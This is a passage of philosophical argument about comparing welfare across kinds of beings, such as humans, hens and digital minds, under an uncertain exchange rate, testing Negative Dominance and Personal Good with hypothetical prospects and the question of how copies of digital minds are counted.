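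Nobody in this example could lead anyone else's life, but that doesn't matter because we only compare what each individual gets with what the same individual would otherwise get. Each individual's own welfare levels are also fully comparable, since more is always better for them. The conflict comes entirely from the range of rates for comparing welfare between the two kinds.

If there is an exact rate r that we do not know, the conflict disappears. The Heads outcome of Prospect 2 is better than both outcomes of Prospect 1 whenever r is less than 1.1, and the Tails outcome is better than both whenever r is more than 1. Every possible value of r meets at least one of these conditions, so we could be sure that Prospect 2 has an outcome better than both outcomes of Prospect 1, even without knowing which one it is. Negative Dominance would then let us prefer Prospect 2.

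As with Sen's ranges, narrowing the range does not remove the conflict, because we can adjust the size of the benefits. Suppose we replace Dot and Dex with two hens, and a hen's unit is worth between 0.1 and 0.5 human units. If each hen gets four units instead of one, her benefit is worth between 0.4 and 2 human units. That is still less than a human's benefit at some rates and more at others, so the same argument applies.

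An egalitarian might say that the outcomes of Prospect 2 are better than they look, because they treat the members of each kind alike. But this equality would have to be worth more than 0.9 human units, nearly as much as Clara's whole benefit under Prospect 1, to make the Tails outcome better than the outcomes of Prospect 1 at every rate. It would have to be worth more than 8.9 human units to do the same for the Heads outcome.

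The example depends on how we count digital minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* mentions that it can be hard to tell where one moral patient ends and another begins in AI systems, since the same hardware or software may serve many roles. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. If Dot and Dex are one individual running twice, that individual gets one unit for certain under Prospect 1 and an even chance of two units or none under Prospect 2. Neither stochastically dominates the other, so Personal Good no longer determines which prospect is better.
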